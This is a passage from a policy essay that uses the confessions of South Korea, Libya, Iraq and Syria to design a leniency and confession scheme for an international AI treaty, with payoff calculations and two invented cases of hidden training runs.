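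South Korea also confessed after taking on a new treaty duty. It had twice refused to let inspectors visit a laser laboratory. In February 2004, a stricter inspection agreement called an Additional Protocol came into force and required a much fuller declaration. With that declaration in August, South Korea admitted that scientists had secretly enriched uranium in 2000, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). They made only 200 milligrams, but some of it reached 77% uranium-235, not far below the level typical of weapons.

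The government said it had discovered the experiments only that June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* also reports that the research institute did not tell its ministry until then. If so, the new duty worked partly by making the government ask its own laboratories what they had done.

South Korea's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors had to uncover some of the work on uranium metal themselves, and South Korea described an older enrichment experiment only after they asked about it. The country had also taken more than four years to admit a 1982 plutonium experiment after inspectors first raised it.

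The agency's Board called the failure to report a "serious concern" but welcomed South Korea's cooperation and noted that the quantities were small, according to its chairman's conclusion (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts this with the treatment of Iran, which had used 8 kg of uranium in similar experiments, compared with South Korea's 3.5 kg. Iran had also secretly built a large enrichment plant, which is a good reason to treat it more severely. But neither government could have looked up in advance how a confession would affect its treatment.

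### Libya's bargain

By early 2002 Libya had paid at least $100 million for an enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology through a network of suppliers. In March 2003 Libya told British intelligence that it wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) describes the secret talks that followed. Tobey worked on the staff of the US National Security Council and interviewed several of the negotiators.

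For months Libya asked for signs of goodwill and resisted inspections. On October 3, the German-owned ship BBC China docked at the Italian port of Taranto, where authorities removed five containers labeled "used machine parts". The containers held thousands of parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Four days later a British officer confronted Libya with the evidence, and within two weeks American and British experts were visiting Libyan sites.

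Libya still confessed in stages. During the first visit its staff concealed much of the nuclear program. In November an American negotiator handed over a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the program's head. In December the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons and presented a warhead design. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the case, Libya consistently confessed only what the other side already knew.

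The Americans and British promised very little. President George W. Bush offered Libya a return to "the community of nations" after verified disarmament, and Prime Minister Tony Blair told Muammar Gaddafi that both countries would respond positively to a clear public statement. Gaddafi's foreign minister made that statement on December 19.

Relief then followed disarmament. In January 2004 an American plane flew out two tons of uranium compound, missile guidance sets and crucial centrifuge parts, and in March a ship took most of the rest. Washington ended its travel ban in February, began easing sanctions in April and lifted most of what remained in September, according to Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*

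The IAEA's Board was also lenient with Libya. In March 2004 it ruled that Libya had broken its inspection agreement, but it reported the violation to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for putting things right. *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (Annan, 2004) passed this decision to the Council.

Libya's nuclear confession was good but incomplete. Its first account left out attempts to buy designs for a heavy-water plant, and inspectors learned of those attempts from a supplier's former employees. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008) calls Libya's account "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase the agency uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement.

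Libya was less honest about chemical weapons. It declared 3,563 bombs, all of them empty, and 23.62 tonnes of mustard agent, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. After Gaddafi's fall, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent.

### Why Libya confessed

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. Cheney pointed out that Libya announced the decision five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Gaddafi was certainly frightened. But Jentleson and Whytock cite an American negotiator, Martin Indyk, who says that Libya had offered in May 1999 to give up the programs. Libya had also made its most important admissions before Saddam's capture, and the capture made Gaddafi hesitate until Blair called him.

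Sanctions gave Libya a reason to want a deal. Its oil output was half its 1970s peak, and a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. The UN lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for bombing two airliners, but the United States kept its own, partly because of the weapons programs, according to the Arms Control Association. Sanctions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Libya had expanded its nuclear program while under them.

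*They Will Laugh at Us* puts more weight on reassurance. Gaddafi feared that a confession would give the United States an excuse to attack. After the September 11 attacks, he believed American threats but still bought more nuclear equipment. His son later said that the quiet handling of the BBC China persuaded him that the British and Americans were sincere. Some of this evidence comes from Libyan officials, who had an obvious reason to talk about trust rather than fear.

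Jentleson and Whytock conclude that Libya gave in because of credible pressure, careful diplomacy and economic trouble at home. That seems right. Sanctions gave Libya a reason to make a deal, and the seized shipment made denial useless, but Gaddafi also had to believe that he would be safer after confessing. A single case cannot show how much each factor mattered.

### Gaddafi's fall in 2011

Gaddafi was safer for about seven years. In 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to use force against each other. In March 2011 Gaddafi used his army against an uprising, and the Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. A seven-month NATO campaign followed (Wedgwood and Dorn, 2015, *NATO's Libya Campaign 2011*), and rebels killed him that October.

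The 2003 bargain barely figured in the American decision to intervene. *They Will Laugh at Us* draws on several participants' memoirs, none of which describes a senior adviser raising the bargain. A few younger staff did worry that countries like Iran would conclude they needed nuclear weapons.

North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been preparation for an invasion, and Iran's supreme leader mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. Their account is too simple, because the intervention was a response to attacks on civilians, and Libya had been years away from a working bomb. But a ruler deciding whether to confess will care more about surviving than about the legal grounds for an air campaign.

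### Iraq and Syria

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. Iraq then hid a biological weapons program for four years. On August 8, 1995, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Twelve days later, Iraqi officials took the chief UN inspector to Kamel's chicken farm, where crates held more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq now blamed Kamel for the concealment and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash program to build a nuclear weapon.

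Iraq gained nothing from its confession, which proved that four years of declarations had been false and left inspectors little reason to believe the next one. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but it could never prove this because no inspectors had been present.

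Syria had a much clearer incentive. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria avoided them by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Eliminating those chemicals was a gain, but Syria learned that an incomplete declaration was enough to stop the strikes. International investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017.

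By the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors had raised 26 problems with Syria's chemical weapons declaration and resolved only seven. The new government had little reason to protect Assad's secrets, and in 2025 it gave inspectors access to sites and documents. They now suspected that more than 100 sites might be connected with the program, far more than Assad had declared. In South Africa, too, the president who gave up nuclear weapons had not started the country's weapons program. An AI treaty should therefore give every new government its own chance to confess.

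### When a state has somebody to race

Iraq behaved like a cartel member that has heard a partner is talking to the authorities. It opened the chicken farm two days before UN inspectors interviewed Kamel. No other state could have reported the program first, but a defector could. The inspectorate could encourage states to confess first by offering asylum to senior officials as well as engineers. It should also warn defectors against going home. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

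Suppliers can also put pressure on a state. Khan's network made and shipped Libya's centrifuge equipment through companies and other entities in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Switzerland and South Africa. These suppliers wanted money and had no particular loyalty to Libya. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network before Libya confessed, but Libya gave the IAEA detailed records of its payments. The agency compared Libya's account with what members of the network said. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and was pardoned the next day.

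A confession by one customer can also worry the others. In January 2004, a month after Libya's announcement, Iran acknowledged receiving drawings of an advanced centrifuge, which it had left out of a supposedly full declaration three months earlier. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Iran expected Libya's disclosures to expose it.

An AI treaty should require a confessing state to name its suppliers and hand over its payment records. It should also keep a separate queue for suppliers, so that the first supplier to confess can still get immunity after the state has confessed. The state may know only the broker who sold it the chips, while the broker knows who else bought some.

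### When a state has no partner

A state that builds its own chips and trains a forbidden model on a military base has no partner that might confess first, so only the risk of outside detection can make it confess. In the earlier example, with a gain of 30 and a penalty of 100, such a state would confess once the chance of detection passed 30%.

That assumes that a state that confesses will go unpunished. If the state thinks there is a 20% chance that others will punish it in full anyway, it expects to lose 20 on average by confessing, and will confess only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If it puts the chance of punishment at 70%, it would stay silent even if it were sure that inspectors would catch it. No court can order a great power to keep its promise of leniency, and a new president or prime minister may not feel bound by it. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement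 with Iran and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping within the agreement's main limits.

Sanctions relief can prompt a state to confess at a lower chance of detection than immunity can, because it ends a penalty the state is already under. Suppose sanctions imposed on suspicion already cost the state 25, and a confession would end them. If the state trusted the promise of relief, it would confess once the chance of detection passed 5%.

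But this method is dangerous if the suspicion is wrong, because an innocent state has nothing to confess and so cannot earn relief. Iraq was roughly in this position once it had destroyed its weapons. So a suspected state must also be able to end sanctions by opening its sites and records.

Inspectors should show a state that is cheating alone enough evidence to make denial pointless, but withhold some to test whether its confession is complete. When several firms share a secret, withholding details of the case from each of them can make them race to confess. Libya had nobody to race, and it confessed only when negotiators showed it proof.

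### Terms for an AI treaty

The best time for a state to confess is when it joins. The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days to submit its chip register. A declaration window of about 180 days, the time an Additional Protocol allows for a first declaration, would give governments longer to question their own laboratories. The window should cover only work done before the state signed the treaty. Otherwise a state could finish a forbidden training run during the window and declare it without penalty.

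Relief should shrink as the inspectorate learns more:

| When the state confesses | What it gets |
|---|---|
| During the window | No penalty, and no finding that it broke the treaty |
| Later, but before inspectors ask | No sanctions, but it gives up the model and the chips that trained it |
| After inspectors ask, but before they can prove it | Half the usual sanctions, and the same surrender |
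| After they can prove it | No relief for that violation, but relief for any others it reveals |

The treaty should publish this scale so that governments know whether to expect South Korea's treatment or Iran's. A state should lose the relief if it hides something important in its confession, but not if it corrects an honest mistake. A new government should get a fresh 180 days to declare what its predecessors did.

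Each sanction should also punish one named violation. In 1998 the United States and Britain tied the UN sanctions on Libya to the airliner bombing and left the US sanctions tied to weapons. Libya could then get relief from the UN sanctions by settling the bombing, without first settling everything else.

Inspectors must be present when the state dismantles anything. In South Africa, the IAEA counted a component as destroyed only if rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. Destroying chips can meet that test, and inspectors can also ship chips abroad, as the Americans did with Libya's centrifuges. Deleting a model fails the test if one copy survives, because the state can restore the model from that copy at almost no cost.

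The state should therefore keep its operating records until inspectors have checked them. Suppose it admits to using 2,000 hidden chips for 90 days but reports only one training run of 10²⁴ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that run would take about 700,000 of the 4.3 million chip-hours available. The state would have to explain the other 3.6 million, enough for five more runs of the same size.

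Protection against reprisal has to be narrow enough for other governments to accept. Members could agree never to use a confession as grounds for force or new sanctions, but they should remain free to respond to a later massacre. Existing sanctions should end automatically when inspectors certify that the confessing state has dismantled its program, unless a large majority of members votes to keep them. A neutral country could hold the state's frozen money and release it after the same certification. A confessing state would also have an advantage that Gaddafi lacked, because an AI treaty would restrict every member. He gave up his program while the countries pressing him kept their nuclear weapons.

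The United States and China would be the hardest governments to persuade to confess. The five that confessed were all weaker than the countries pressing them or depended on those countries for protection or trade. The United States and China could resist pressure from almost anyone except each other. Neither would want to admit a violation first and then learn that the other had declared nothing. To avoid this, they could leave sealed declarations with the inspectorate, which would open both on the last day of the window.

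## Testing a draft scheme on two invented cases

The offer to states is the last of the design choices. A draft scheme could combine one choice from each step:

1. Any firm or person that knowingly took part can apply. The first firm to confess gets full immunity, which also covers its staff. An employee who reports first gets immunity and a reward.
2. Executives responsible for a violation face prison, developers lose their chip supply, and suppliers lose access to markets.
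3. Inspectors make a minimum number of random visits each year, and a separate team traces missing chips.
4. The second firm to confess gets 25% off if it adds something new. Organizers can get immunity only before an inquiry opens.
5. The inspectorate issues a single marker that binds every member state. The confessor has 48 hours to supply urgent facts and 30 days for the rest.
6. Any member state can punish a violator that has sales, assets or staff there.
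7. A government order is no defense for a firm, but a firm that reports the order at its first safe opportunity gets immunity.
8. States that confess get relief on a published scale, which shrinks as inspectors learn more.

### Case one: three firms deceive every government

In this invented case, a lab in Canada, a cloud company in Malaysia and a chip reseller in Singapore hide a forbidden training run. The lab rents 2,000 chips for 90 days in a building that the cloud company never registered. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run could use about six times the computation the MIRI draft allows. The reseller supplied the chips and lied to the inspectorate about where they were going. All three countries belong to the treaty, and none of their governments knows about the run.

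Satellites would probably miss the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centers drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. An image classifier cited in the paper found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The building in this case draws about 2 megawatts, and its cooling equipment could be mistaken for a hospital's or a supermarket's. Suppose the chance of outside detection is 10%, mostly from tracing the chips.

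For the calculation, take the reseller and the cloud company. Each gains 30 from the secret, mostly through future orders, and faces a penalty of 100. As in the earlier two-party example, the reseller should confess if it thinks the cloud company is more than 29% likely to do so. This threshold changes with the penalty and the chance of detection:

| Chance of outside detection | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 200 |
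|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52% | 33% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 17% | 0% |

At 0%, the reseller should confess even if it trusts the cloud company completely. (The table leaves out the small effect of the second confessor's discount.)

Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold more than doubling the chance of detection, because a heavier penalty also makes it worse to let a partner confess first. A penalty of 200 with a 5% chance of detection gives a silent firm the same average penalty as 100 with a 10% chance, but the threshold is 17% instead of 29%. Harrington describes supporting laboratory experiments by Bigoni and colleagues, in which participants colluded less when the fine was higher and the chance of detection proportionally lower. Raising the penalty only works while the reseller can pay it.

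The reseller starts to have doubts on a Monday, when inspectors make a random visit to one of the cloud company's registered sites and check serial numbers. They find nothing wrong, but the reseller hears about the visit, and its contact at the cloud company stops returning calls. The reseller raises its estimate of the chance that the cloud company will confess from 10% to 40%. It also raises its estimate of the chance of outside detection to 15%, which lowers the threshold to 23%.

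On Wednesday the reseller's lawyer applies for a marker and learns that nobody else has applied. By Friday the reseller has handed over the serial numbers, payment records and delivery address, while still answering the cloud company's messages.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could enter an unregistered building only if the American and Chinese governments both approved the visit, and Malaysia would then have 24 hours to open the site. During that time officials could watch the building and search vehicles leaving it, which should keep the chips in place, but staff inside could still delete the model. Scher suggests international search warrants, which an international judge appointed with the host country's consent might have to approve. The judge could sign a warrant on Friday night, and inspectors could enter on Saturday morning before the cloud company had any warning.

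The inspectors find the chips, but the reseller never knew which lab was using them. The cloud company knows, and it can still earn the 25% discount by naming the lab and handing over the training logs. If there were no discount, the company might keep quiet and the lab might escape.

The case also shows a mistake in the draft. The first confessor must stop the training run within 48 hours, but a reseller cannot do that. The rule should require each party to stop only what it controls.

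The reseller changes its mind based on a guess about its partner. If its contact had called back on Monday, the reseller might have stayed silent, as the participants in the two American chip-smuggling cases apparently did until investigators found them.

### Case two: a government orders the run

In the second invented case, the same three firms are all in one country, and its government orders the run. That government may now punish anyone who confesses, and foreign authorities can collect only part of the penalty.

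Let R be the average cost of the home government's retaliation. An R of 10 could mean a 10% chance that the government identifies the confessor and does it 100 worth of harm. F is now only the part of the penalty that foreign authorities can collect. V, s and q are still the gain, the chance of outside detection and the chance that the partner confesses. The formula for silence stays the same, but confession is now worth

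−qF/2 − R

so it pays only if

q > (V − sF + R) / (V − sF + F/2)

With V still 30 and s still 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Cost of retaliation | Collectable penalty of 100 | Collectable penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 74% |
| 5 | 36% | 87% |
| 10 | 43% | 100% |

At 100%, a firm never gains by confessing, even if it is certain its partner will confess. In this example, losing most of the collectable penalty weakens the incentive to confess more than the retaliation does.

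Adding more firms makes the problem worse. Suppose n firms share the secret and all the others confess. A firm that stays silent pays F. One that joins them has a 1/n chance of being first, so it pays (n − 1)/n of F on average, the same share that Harrington and Chang use for a race among cartel members. It also suffers R. Joining therefore pays only if

R < F/n

With a collectable penalty of 20, a race can occur only if R is below 10 for two firms, 6.7 for three and 4 for five. A government can therefore stop a race in a large group with a milder threat than it would need for two firms.

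Better protection and rewards would help, but not enough. If anonymous channels and asylum for informants' families cut the chance of retaliation from 10% to 2%, R would fall to 2 and the threshold to 79%. Scher points to the American securities regulator's program, which pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But the authorities could collect only 20 from a partner, and a reward of 30% of that, or 6, would lower the threshold only from 100% to 91%. A firm that trusted its partner completely would need a reward of more than 38, almost twice the amount collected.

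### Adding a supplier outside the government's control

If the reseller were back in Singapore, with the other facts unchanged, the government that ordered the run could not easily punish it, so R would be close to zero. Singapore could collect the full penalty of 100, and the reseller's threshold would return to 29%.

The reseller still has no reason to race the others to confess, because it knows that the lab and the cloud company are too frightened to do so. If it puts their chance of confessing at zero, it will confess only when the chance of outside detection is above 30%. At 10%, silence is still worth 20 to it.

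A reward above 20 would make up the difference and persuade the reseller to confess. Treaty members could pay it from the 40 in fines they could collect from the other two firms. They might have to pay the reward before collecting the fines, since the home government would probably resist.

A second foreign supplier could restore the race to confess. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, so a Dutch firm might have sold the cooling equipment. If that firm knows the site is secret and faces the same penalty as the first supplier, each supplier has a partner who is free to confess. Each should confess if it thinks the other is more than 29% likely to do so. Inspectors mapping a country's foreign suppliers should therefore look for projects that need at least two.

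Even then, a supplier may know only where the equipment went. If the American or Chinese government ordered the run, it can veto the inspection under the MIRI draft. The other members could still confront that government with the supplier's records, and it could confess for partial relief if they did not yet have proof.

### Measuring violations, not confessions

The best sign of success would be fewer violations. As with cartels, the number of confessions or convictions is a poor guide to this.

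*Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) mentions random sampling as a way to measure crimes like tax evasion, but says it would be difficult for cartels. An AI inspectorate can use its random visits to measure violations at registered sites.

For unregistered sites, the inspectorate could use the duration test that economists apply to cartels. If the sites it discovers soon after a reform had operated longer than those it found before, the reform is probably working. However, Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, caution that discovered cartels may not be typical of all cartels. An inspectorate that found only three or four hidden sites a year would also learn very little from this test.

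### When nobody applies

If nobody applies for leniency, everyone may be complying, or violators may be afraid to confess. If random inspections keep finding violations and still nobody applies, the offer is failing. If the inspections find none, compliance is more likely but not certain. For example, if 28 of 1,000 registered sites were breaking the rules, inspectors who visited 100 of the sites would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong.

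For unregistered sites, the inspectorate should check how many chips it can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million AI chips may have no traceable owner. That is 500 times as many as the firms used in case one, so an inspectorate with that many chips unaccounted for could not take an empty leniency queue as evidence of compliance. It could also interview researchers and suppliers, which Scher and Thiergart say can add confidence that no secret project exists.

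The inspectorate could test whether applicants are right to fear leaks by filing a dummy confession about an empty warehouse and watching who turns up. If the local police arrive before the inspectors, somebody has leaked the application.

An inspection can expose an informant. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, therefore argue that an authority should make its response to reports less revealing. Suppose there is a 2% chance that somebody has reported a particular site. If inspectors visit only reported sites, a visit proves that somebody reported it. If they also visit 10% of unreported sites at random, a visit implies only a 17% chance that somebody reported it.

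Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend getting people to complain first, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention more revealing. An inspectorate could start by acting on half of its reports and visiting 5% of other sites, then double both rates. The 17% would stay the same, so a visit would reveal no more than before about whether someone had reported the site. But ignoring half the reports at first could let a 90-day training run finish. An AI inspectorate should act on every serious report from the start and protect informants by making more random visits.

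### When applications follow inspections

If firms apply for leniency only after inspectors have visited them or their partners, violations are coming to light mainly because of inspections. To see how often this happens, the inspectorate should record for each application whether inspectors had recently visited anyone involved.

Random visits allow a fairer test, because the inspectorate can compare later leniency applications from the visited firms' business partners with those from other firms' partners. If the visited firms' partners apply much more often, that would be good evidence that visits cause confessions, and a reason not to cut the inspection budget when applications are plentiful.

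Inspections may not increase disclosure. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with 551 that had not used the agency's disclosure policy but had been caught breaking the law. It found no evidence that inspections increased disclosure. Those companies were not competing with a partner for a single grant of immunity, so an AI scheme might produce a different result.

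### When firms confess only to minor violations

The EPA's policy also shows how a program that receives many reports can miss serious violations. It reduces fines for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. The agency considered it a success, but *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. Companies were more likely to confess to reporting errors than to illegal emissions.

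An AI firm could exploit the scheme by confessing to late paperwork to look honest while hiding a training run. The inspectorate should compare the violations firms confess to with those that random inspections find, using a common measure such as chip-hours. If the typical confession involves 20 chips and the typical discovery involves 2,000, the scheme is probably attracting minor cases rather than serious ones.

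A firm that confesses to a small violation may be hiding a larger one, or it may have found its paperwork errors first. To tell which, inspectors could pick one in ten confessing firms at random and account for all the chips each one has. A firm whose leaders had hidden a larger violation should lose its immunity for the smaller one.
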